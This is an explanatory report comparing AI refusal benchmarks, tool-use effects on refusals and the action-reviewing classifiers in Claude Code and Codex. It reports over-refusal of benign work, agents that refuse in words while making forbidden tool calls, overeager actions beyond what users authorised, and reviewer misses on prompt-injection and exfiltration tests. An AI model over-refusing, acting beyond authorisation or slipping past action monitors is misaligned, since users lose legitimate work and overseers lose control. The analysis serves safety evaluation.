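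Later results from Wang and colleagues do not support a general rule that third-party harnesses draw more refusals, although the result above looks like strong evidence for one. The table gives the number of refusals in 333 runs for each model they tested in more than one harness, except Grok 4.6, which hardly refused at all.

| Model | Maker's harness | Pi | Mini-SWE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 115 | 103 | – |
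| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98 | 114 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 55 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 105 | 103 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 113 | 118 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 101 | 106 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95 | 96 | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9 | 21 |

GPT-5.5, which had refused about three times as often in Pi as in Codex, now refused almost equally often in both. The seven models that ran in both their maker's harness and Pi refused a total of 684 times in their makers' harnesses and 695 times in Pi. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise, since each question ran three times and a change on four questions could account for 12 refusals. The third-party harness Mini-SWE-Agent had a larger effect. Opus 5 refused a little over half as often in it as in Pi, while Gemini 3.7 Flash refused more than twice as often.

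Differences between the two benchmarks could explain why GPT-5.5's gap disappeared. Agents had internet access in the surveillance tasks but not in the later ones, and the questions were different. The researchers also had to identify blocks by signatures that vary with the harness, so they may have missed some in one harness and counted them as wrong answers.

Providers also change their filters between tests. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% within three months, while those of GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell. So a fair test of two harnesses would have to alternate between them on the same days. Until someone does that, it seems safest to assume that the choice of harness can change refusal rates a lot, and that nobody can predict from a harness's name whether it will raise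 or lower them.

### Why a bare refusal rate misranks models

A high refusal rate could mean that a system catches dangerous requests or that it blocks everything. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is designed to distinguish these cases. It uses plain prompts with a short, neutral system prompt and no harness. Its 141 prompts form 47 sets of three, each of which keeps the task the same but changes the target protein. One set asks for a binder, a protein that attaches tightly to a target. The target is a human protein in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a toxin made by *Staphylococcus aureus* in the dual-use version. The researchers sent each prompt to 19 models five times and had a panel of other language models classify the answers.

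They scored each model with Youden's J, a measure from diagnostic medicine:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

J is the share of dual-use prompts that the model refuses (the true-positive rate) minus the share of benign prompts that it refuses (the false-positive rate). This equals 1 minus the sum of the false-negative and false-positive rates. J is 1 for a perfect system, 0 for one that refuses both kinds of prompt equally often, and negative for one that refuses benign prompts more often.

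The last column in the table uses a different set of dangerous prompts, explained below.

| Model | Overall refusal rate | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J | J with "should-refuse" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
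| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 has the highest refusal rate but barely distinguishes between benign and dual-use prompts. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh of 19 by refusal rate and first by J. The overall refusal rate is roughly the average of the rates for the three prompt tiers, while J is the difference between two of those rates, so you can't infer one measure from the other.

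The overall refusal rate rose by about 16 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, but 21 of the 23 newly refused prompts were benign and the other two were borderline. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt. A provider looking only at the overall rate could mistake the increase for better protection. On Applied Scientific Intelligence's live *RefusalBench* leaderboard, the later Opus 4.8 refuses 57% of benign prompts, a partial recovery, though a partly different panel judged its answers.

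J has weaknesses too. It weights both error rates equally, so a filter that blocks 30% of benign requests and misses no harmful ones scores 0.7, the same as one that blocks no benign requests and misses 30% of harmful ones. Those two filters would suit very different purposes. J also doesn't account for how rare harmful requests are. And because it counts each answer as either refused or not, it doesn't capture hedging. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, refused only 17% of dual-use prompts but gave partial, caveated help on another 64%.

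The choice of dangerous prompts affects the score even more. The last column replaces the dual-use prompts with 15 that any model should refuse, because they openly seek to make something more harmful and mention no defensive or medical purpose. With these prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rises from 0.13 to 0.92. The model refuses obviously dangerous requests but mostly helps when a request for ordinary research involves a dangerous protein. The leaderboard ranks models by J calculated with the 15 prompts, while the paper mainly uses J calculated with the dual-use prompts, so their scores are not comparable.

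### Signs of a filter in plain prompts

RefusalBench does not report provider blocks and model refusals separately for each model, but for the Anthropic models, every refusal of the 15 "should-refuse" prompts came back marked as filtered content. Weidener and colleagues therefore treat their large gap between Anthropic and other providers as a property of the route to the model, including any filter, and not of the model alone.

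Weidener and colleagues also tried four other system prompts on a sample of 36 prompts. Amazon's Nova Pro went from a refusal rate of 0% to 86.7% when instructed to decline whenever in doubt, as a model that follows instructions should. Opus 4.7's rate varied by only 5.6 points and Sonnet 4.6's by 6.7. The researchers interpret this stability as a sign of a filter that works independently of the model's instructions.

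The inference is reasonable but weaker than it looks. Both Claude models refused all borderline and dual-use prompts under every system prompt, so only the benign refusal rate could vary. Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% of benign prompts under the original system prompt and 61.7% when the system prompt described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work. Campbell and colleagues had found a similar effect when student defenders stated that they were authorised. The instructions evidently affected something in Anthropic's system, whether the filter or the model.

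### Disagreement about what to refuse

The two main benchmarks define errors differently. In BioSecBench-Refusal, designing peptides that bind to cobratoxin is routine work, so refusing it raises the false-positive rate. In RefusalBench, designing a binder for a *Staphylococcus* toxin is dual-use, so refusing it raises the true-positive rate and improves J. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that their dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research context, and that without expert review they cannot say which refusals of those prompts are justified.

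Wintermute and colleagues are similarly careful not to claim that an ideal agent would never refuse their routine tasks. They treat the refusal rate on these tasks as a measure of strictness, which each provider may set differently. A 74% refusal rate therefore reflects a stricter standard than that of the journals that published the underlying research, but some of those refusals may not be mistakes.

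Their finding that filters refuse routine tasks more often than hazardous ones also depends on how they wrote the tasks. Many routine tasks contain words that could trigger a filter, while the authors wrote the hazardous ones to avoid such words. Real attackers may be less careful, so a filter that refuses routine tasks more often on this benchmark could still stop many of them. The authors also had a complaint to investigate. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes one of them, Patrick Boyle, describing work with frontier AI in May 2026: "my daily experience is one of frustration". This doesn't invalidate the measurements, but their tasks are a poor guide to how often an average biologist would be blocked.

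A third benchmark suggests that over-refusal is uncommon when people only ask questions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) contains 542 prompts written by 15 specialists, including 144 that models should always answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested 52 models. Almost all of them answered nearly all of the 144 prompts, and the lowest-scoring model answered 75%. Most of the questions that models wrongly refused were close to dangerous topics.

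This result differs from the one in RefusalBench, where Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of benign prompts, but the two benchmarks use different kinds of prompts. BioTIER's harmless prompts cover benign biology and general or widely known facts about risky subjects. RefusalBench's prompts request design methods, and its refusal rates vary widely by task. For human protein targets, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. People usually ask agents to carry out work, so their experience is likely to be closer to RefusalBench's results.

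BioTIER also provides a rare comparison of a model's responses before and after its provider added a filter. SecureBio attributes the rise in Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts to new provider blocks, and the model's answers to the harmless prompts did not change. So a provider can block more dangerous questions without blocking more harmless ones, at least when the harmless ones are mostly requests for information. Nobody has published the same comparison for agents, where the filter would also have to process files, tool results and a long history.

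## Experiments on how tools change a model's own refusals

In the biology benchmarks, the models declined few of the tasks that got past a provider's filter. One reason may be that a model refuses less once it has tools. This error is the opposite of a false positive: the model does harmful work that it would have refused in chat. Developers can try to correct it by making the model more cautious or by checking its actions as it works, but either remedy can also block legitimate work.

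### Refusals that do not carry over from chat

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares what models say with what they do, using 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three. The first prompt in a set makes a request in plain chat, the second makes it with tools available, and the third adds pressure to comply. Half of the prompts are harmful and half are benign, and they cover finance, healthcare, education and law. Each field has five tools, for tasks such as placing trades or looking up patients. Fixed rules mark a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it requests protected data or leaves out a required approval. These rules also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of benign runs, depending on the model.

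The five open-weight models refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests in chat. When given tools and no added pressure, the models made unsafe calls on 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate, although it had refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, partly because it seldom used tools. It made calls on 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It made calls on only 40% of benign requests, while Llama 3.1 70B did so on 83%.

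Sometimes a model refuses and acts in the same turn. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it could not retrieve a patient's record without a proper access request, but called the record tool anyway. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found the same behaviour in all six frontier models tested. When the system prompt encouraged GPT-5.2 to use tools, 79% of the harmful conversations that ended in a written refusal also contained a forbidden call. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), about a third of the harmful calls made by seven open-weight models came with a written refusal. Anyone who reads only the final message will count these cases as refusals.

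Cartagena and Teixeira also ran 3,887 legitimate requests, and their rules flagged 3.8%. The rules flagged none of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs and 14.2% of DeepSeek V3.2's. In one case, DeepSeek had to check a single setting, found it, and then fetched the entire configuration, secrets included. Whether that flag was a false positive is debatable, because the request was legitimate but the call went well beyond it.

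Gupta and colleagues changed both the tools and the wording of their prompts, so their results can't separate the two effects. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* separates them by keeping each harmful task the same and varying the instructions around it. Describing the model as an agent in the system prompt made little difference. Showing the models the relevant tools lowered refusal rates in all eight by 6 to 39 percentage points, even though the instructions told them to answer in words. When the models were shown the tools and told to use them, refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 points lower than in plain chat. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest drop, from 94% to 10%.

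### The same effect with images

Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested 11 models that accept images, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, with ordinary tools for zooming in, labelling objects, reading text and running code. On three benchmarks of harmful questions about pictures, having tools raised the share of requests that the models failed to refuse by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. Provider filters may have influenced the results for closed models, but the researchers ran the open-weight models on their own hardware, and those models' average failure rate rose from 40.7% to 47.7%.

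Some individual results went against these averages. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 545 requests only when it had no tools, and 214 only when it had them. Some of those reversals are probably random, since the closed models ran with their default sampling settings.

Takehi and colleagues suggest that tool results draw the model's attention away from the original request. Failures became more common as the number of tool calls grew, but a model that has decided to refuse has little reason to keep calling tools, so the causation could run the other way. More convincingly, repeating the original question and image just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average, though the model also got a second attempt at its answer, which may account for some of the gain. All the prompts were harmful, so the test doesn't show whether the reminder would also make models refuse harmless questions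 more often.

This result is compatible with the earlier finding by Sun and colleagues that models became safer after a series of ordinary tool tasks. In their experiment, the model had finished those tasks before it received the harmful request, whereas here it used its tools on the harmful request itself.

### Harmless questions that a tool suppresses

Tools can also make a model decline questions that have nothing to do with harm. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 simple questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models answered 98.2% correctly without tools, but only 63.5% when they had a related but unnecessary tool, such as one that looks up astronomical data.

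Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy dropped from 99.4% without a tool to 23.4% with one attached, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. When asked to name an instrument that measures wind, it answered correctly without a tool, but with a weather tool attached it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly with the tool attached, so the effect isn't inevitable. Adding a one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's accuracy to 64.4%.

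A user would probably describe Flash-Lite's reply as a refusal, but neither the model's safety training nor a filter need have caused it.

### Steering along the refusal direction

One way to make a model more cautious is to change its internal activity directly. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, or vector. Gupta and colleagues recorded this vector at the point where the model was about to begin its reply. They averaged it over harmful chat prompts and over benign ones, and took the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

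*r* = (*μ*_harmful − *μ*_benign) / ‖*μ*_harmful − *μ*_benign‖.

A prompt's refusal activation is how far its vector extends along the refusal direction, *r*. Tools lowered the average activation in four of the five models. In all five, a lower activation predicted an unsafe call fairly well, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86.

Steering is meant to offset the drop by adding a multiple of the direction *r* to the model's vectors as it runs, so that *x* becomes *x* + *cr*. A larger *c* pushes the model more strongly towards refusing. Each cell in the table starts with the result without steering and ends with the result at the highest tested strength that still gave mostly coherent text. Any middle figure comes from a milder setting.

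| Model | Harmful prompts with an unsafe call | Benign prompts with a tool call | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 39% → 24% | 66% → 63% → 48% | 0% → 1% → 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% → 17% → 1% | 51% → 52% → 5% | 3% → 3% → 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% → 36% → 2% | 93% → 71% → 12% | 3% → 23% → 41% |
| Command R 7B | 12% → 4% | 42% → 40% | 3% → 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12% → 4% | 39% → 7% | 22% → 14% |

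Mild steering sometimes reduced unsafe calls with little side effect. In Mistral, it removed more than a third of them without reducing benign tool use. But no setting removed nearly all unsafe calls without also suppressing most benign tool use or garbling the output. The benign column counts any tool call, correct or not, so steering could harm real tasks more than it appears to.

This seems to be because the direction affects whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. Mild steering reduced the share of harmful prompts on which Llama called a tool from 77% to 49%, but the share of those calls that were unsafe rose from 67% to 73%. Gupta and colleagues also tried resetting the refusal activation to its value in plain chat. This prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four of the models, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. In Gemma it prevented 90%, almost entirely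 in the same way.

### Training an explicit choice to act or refuse

In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to decide when to refuse. They gave the agents a tool for refusing and an optional step for thinking about safety before each action. To teach a model to use both, they had it attempt each task four times. A second language model compared every pair of attempts and chose the safer and more appropriate one, and attempts that won more comparisons received a higher reward. The training tasks included benign ones, so refusing everything should not have earned high rewards.

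They then tested the models on AgentHarm, whose harmful tasks have benign counterparts that differ only in intent. The last column below shows Youden's J (the refusal rate on harmful tasks minus the rate on benign ones), calculated from their results. The two GPT models received the refusal tool and the new instructions but no training.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Benign tasks refused | J |
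|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% → 92% | 0% → 19% | 0.00 → 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0% → 91% | 0% → 24% | 0.00 → 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 0.61 → 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 0.73 → 0.66 |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 0.51 → 0.69 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 0.64 → 0.59 |

Phi-4 is the most relevant case for over-refusal. Training more than halved its refusals of benign tasks and raised its completion of benign tasks on another benchmark from 78% to 91%. But the success rate of hijacking attacks hidden in tool results also rose, from 28% to 39%. The two Qwen3 models got slightly worse at telling harmful tasks from benign ones, as measured by J. Qwen3-4B's main improvement, which J does not reflect, was in completing benign tasks on the other benchmark, where its rate rose from 44% to 85%.

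The gains for the GPT models probably look larger than they were. Before the change, GPT-5 had no recorded refusals but scored only 0.11 on harm, on a scale where 1 is the worst, so it must have been failing or avoiding many harmful tasks in ways the refusal rate didn't capture. The results also depend partly on chance. When the researchers repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B six times, the share of harmful tasks it refused varied from 75% to 94%.

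Training a model to refuse in words seems a less dependable way to control its actions. *Before Retrieval Begins* reports that such training reduced harmful calls and preserved benign tool use in three combinations of model and training recipe, while the other runs gave no clear result.

### Agents that act too readily and agents that keep asking

Many harmful actions by agents begin with a well-meant request that lacks a detail or an approval. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) tested seven models on 120 such requests and on 24 in which the user had supplied whatever was missing. The tasks involved paying bonuses to staff and managing servers. An agent should pause when given an incomplete request and carry out the task when the request is complete.

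The table shows four of the models. The first number in each cell is the share of hazardous requests on which the agent paused or was blocked, and the second is the share of authorised requests it completed.

| Model | No safety policy | Instructions to be careful | Separate check before each tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
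| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

Without a policy, Llama tended to go ahead whether or not it should, while Opus held back on most authorised requests, even though its system prompt said "Do not delay". Mild instructions to avoid guessing and to make sure the user wanted to proceed made GPT-4o almost unusable, because it kept asking for confirmation it already had. The separate check, which resembles the action reviewers in commercial harnesses, reduced false positives for Opus but added them for Llama. Opus improved on both authorised work and safety, while Llama lost 17 points on authorised work and gained 37 on safety.

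Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian conclude that developers can tune the trade-off by choosing how explicit an approval the check demands. That is plausible, but they report results for only one setting. The benefit of the check is also hard to isolate, because the agents in that condition received an extra instruction not to ask again once the user had approved. The sample of 24 authorised requests is small and probably represents only about four distinct situations, since the researchers wrote 24 scenarios and had a language model paraphrase each one five times to reach 144.

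### Blocked actions and finished tasks

A blocked action does little harm if the agent finds an acceptable alternative. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents found one in simulated customer service. The agents attempted 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, three times each, under rules such as checking a customer's identity before changing a booking. The same model, with different instructions, served as a verifier that could reject a proposed action and explain why. The agent then had up to three attempts to get an action approved.

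Enforcement had little effect on how many tasks the agents finished. Giving the verifier the company's rules changed the completion rate by between −3.4 and +0.6 percentage points compared with using no verifier. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, finished 22.7% of airline tasks without the verifier and 23.3% with it. Its completion rate on retail tasks went from 21.2% to 21.5%. The agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with the verifier.

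The verifier did little to make the agents safer. Agents using it finished fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule, and for GPT-OSS-20B the share was 0% in airline tasks and 0.6% in retail. Sah and colleagues also report that the verifier intercepted 94% of the rule-breaking actions GPT-OSS-20B proposed in retail, which is hard to reconcile with that result. The most likely explanation is that their later audit counted violations the verifier had missed. Most of these involved customer or order numbers the model had made up.

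These agents failed about three-quarters of their tasks or more before anyone added a verifier. They had little success to lose, so the results don't show that blocking is harmless to legitimate work. Sessions with a rejection succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for sessions with no rejections or tool errors. Sessions with both a rejection and a tool error succeeded 7.7% of the time, although harder tasks may have produced more of both. The paper notes that the verifiers sometimes confused permitted identity checks with restricted actions, but gives no false-positive rate. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, rates the certainty of the paper's main finding as very low because nobody has replicated it.

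### From test tasks to live traffic

None of these rates applies directly to everyday use of agents. Harmful requests are far more common in the tests, so a larger share of the refusals there are correct. AgentHarm's benign tasks also closely resemble its harmful ones, so models probably refuse them by mistake more often than they would most office or programming work.

The settings are also much simpler than a working harness. Gupta and colleagues scored the calls a model proposed but never ran them, so no agent could notice a problem and stop. Their models had five tools and no memory, while a coding agent may be working with hours of history and thousands of lines of other people's text. Real users can also explain, approve or give up, and scripted or simulated users reproduce this only in part. Even the newest closed models in these experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, have since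 been superseded.

Above all, the tests don't measure how the model's errors combine with those of a content filter. In a commercial product, a filter may stop a harmful request before the model can comply, but it may also stop a harmless request that the model would have handled well. Finding out how often each happens requires sampling real sessions and judging whether each blocked step was legitimate.

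## How classifiers that review each action perform

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested their action reviewers on tool calls from their own employees' sessions, which resemble everyday work more closely than the experiments above. The results matter to a growing number of people because Claude Code was starting interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan by 12 November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

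### How auto mode handles a tool call

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a failing test and push the fix to the team's server. The agent's searches and file reads skip the review because they use read-only tools on a fixed list. Its edits inside the project folder, which the user can undo with version control, also skip the review.

The agent needs a shell command to run the test, and the classifier reviews shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, new subagents and changes to files outside the project. Users can write rules that exempt particular commands, such as a code formatter. Auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would skip the review.

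Anthropic initially ran the classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a long prompt. The fixed part of the prompt explains how to work out what a command would really do and whether the user authorised it. Users can edit the rest, which lists trusted repositories and services, actions to block, and exceptions. By default, more than twenty rules block actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, turning off logging and running code from someone else's repository. One of the few default exceptions allows pushing to the session's working branch, so the push in this example should pass. The classifier should block the agent from retrying a failed deployment with an option that skips the safety check.

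The classifier decides in two stages. It first answers yes or no in one token, with instructions to block when in doubt. Calls that it doesn't flag run. If it flags a call, the classifier rereads the same transcript and reasons step by step before making the final decision. Most calls pass the first stage, so only a small share need the slower and more expensive reasoning.

Auto mode also has checks that warn instead of blocking. When a web page or file seems to contain planted instructions, or a subagent returns work that looks suspect, the agent still receives the content, along with a warning to treat it with suspicion. Anthropic gives no error rates for these checks, but a false positive probably does less harm than a wrongly blocked action.

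### What the reviewer reads

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When Anthropic gave it only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to the usual input, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to present its actions favourably.

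Anthropic published no figures for the alternatives, so it is unclear how many false blocks the classifier avoids by reading the user's messages, or how much accuracy it would lose by reading everything.

Codex's reviewer, by contrast, receives relevant tool results and the progress updates that the agent shows the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, according to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*. It can also run its own read-only checks, but rarely does. In the earlier "cancel my job" example, it might therefore see where the agent found the job's number. The disadvantage is that text planted in a tool result can reach the reviewer.

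Since then, Anthropic has added a few facts to its classifier's input. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the classifier now receives the repository's current status. Before a push, auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. These facts could prevent false blocks as well as accidents, because discarding changes is harmless when there are none to lose. But Anthropic added them to catch more of the dangerous actions and has not reported how they affect legitimate ones.

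Nobody seems to have compared auto mode and Codex's reviewer on the same legitimate work. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare them on attacks, using 72 scenarios with planted instructions, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. Most of this difference came from the models. Without a reviewer, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models and 19.03% against Sol. Codex's reviewer therefore stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while auto mode had almost none to stop.

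### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents. The second contained 52 real overeager actions from sessions where an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to an outsider, known as exfiltration.

| | False positives, employees' calls | False negatives, overeager actions | False negatives, synthetic exfiltration |
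|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of 1,000 legitimate calls, the first stage would block 85, and the second stage would then clear 81 of those. The second stage also wrongly clears about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage caught, and about one in 25 of the exfiltration attempts it caught. This tradeoff is probably worthwhile for long coding sessions, because an agent would be hard to use if about one in twelve of its legitimate commands were blocked.

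In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Many false positives probably depend on the same judgement about consent. A classifier that requires more explicit consent will catch more overeager actions but also block more actions that users thought they had requested.

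The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents about nine of only 52 actions. The true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The exfiltration rate is based on many more cases, but Anthropic generated them for the test, and real attempts may differ.

The 0.4% figure is based on 10,000 calls, so it is a fairly precise estimate for Anthropic's employees, but other companies may see a different rate. Anthropic doesn't say whether the test used the default list of trusted services or one that matched its own systems. A company that kept the defaults might see more false blocks.

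Anthropic also doesn't explain how it established that the 10,000 calls in the test were benign, or say whether they include file reads and project edits, which never reach the classifier. If half of the calls were file reads or project edits, the false-positive rate among reviewed calls would be 0.8%.

The classifier has also changed since the test. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack it, and then strengthened it against the attacks that had worked. Its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A stricter classifier may also block more legitimate work, so the 0.4% false-positive rate may be out of date. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement doesn't include a new one.

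Outside researchers have also begun to test auto mode. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares several ways of approving a coding agent's commands, including auto mode. It used GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so it tests Anthropic's rules and two-stage design with other companies' models. Its results therefore can't confirm the error rates of the classifier that Claude Code users get.

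### After a denial

An agent in Claude Code's auto mode can usually recover from a false denial by finding another approach, until it reaches the limit of three denials in a row or twenty in a session. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. The difference matters in very long sessions, because Claude Code counts every denial in the session while older denials drop out of Codex's count. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, Claude Code would reach twenty false denials after about 5,000 reviewed calls on average.

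Anthropic gives no figure for how often a retry succeeds, but Trębacz and colleagues report that agents inside OpenAI found an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials. In their illustrative snapshot, the reviewer denied seven of 720 requests. The agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. If the user has left an agent working overnight, stopping to ask could delay the work by several hours.

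These figures combine correct and mistaken denials, and a mistaken one may be harder to recover from. When a reviewer correctly stops an agent from deleting a shared database to free up space, there is probably a safer way to free it. But if the reviewer wrongly blocks a push the user asked for, the push may be the only reasonable way to complete the task.

Users can sometimes override a false positive. In Codex, the user can approve a denied action for one retry. The reviewer receives this approval but can still deny the action if the policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of denial. In Claude Code, Anthropic has made some denials absolute. The classifier should never approve exfiltration, even when the user asks for it. A developer who wants to send code to an outside service must run the command personally or leave auto mode, so false positives in this category are more disruptive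 than most.

Occasionally a denial is itself dangerous. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes a security researcher's test in which auto mode blocked an agent's attempt to stop a malicious process.

### Human reviewers and the same dangerous commands

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and Anthropic ran auto mode on the same commands.

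The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic's totals imply these counts:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

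This is good evidence that auto mode catches more than a tired person clicking through prompts, but it doesn't measure over-refusal. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or auto mode rejected the harmless commands in these sessions. The 0.4% false-positive rate is not a substitute, because it comes from different commands and an earlier version of the classifier.

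The testers may also have been less careful than developers usually are, because they were working on practice code, where a mistaken approval would have no consequences for them. Anthropic argues that real users are careless too, because they approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. The 97% is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users even reject a larger share of commands than auto mode rejects of benign commands, probably because they sometimes change their minds or prefer a different approach. The decline over the course of a session is better evidence that people stop paying attention.

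Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The manual sessions may therefore have included more work that could cause serious harm.

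### Denials in customers' sessions

The best published figure from outside the two companies comes from Gusto, a software company that serves small businesses. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of Gusto's session transcripts since mid-May 2026 contained at least one auto mode denial. Vorwerck calls this evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate tasks.

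The figure doesn't establish either point, because it doesn't separate correct denials from mistaken ones. If each session had about 26 reviewed calls and errors were independent, false positives alone would affect 10% of sessions at Anthropic's rate of 0.4%. Most of the denials may also have been correct. To find out, someone at Gusto would have to read a sample of them and decide what the user had authorised.

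Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that auto mode had rarely intervened and had been justified when it did. In Kunsman's experience, it stepped in when the agent was drifting from the original request. But this is one engineer's impression, and Kunsman's sessions usually last about twenty minutes, so they have fewer chances for a false block than an overnight run.

Users also turn auto mode off for some of their riskiest work, which affects any denial rate. Kunsman checks each tool call by hand when working on production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same when Claude reviews a colleague's code. Some customers also change the classifier. At Garner Health, teams that handle core intellectual property learned to make the classifier's prompt more or less permissive. Gusto's 10% denial rate therefore may not apply to a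 company with different settings or habits.

### Error rates for Codex's reviewer

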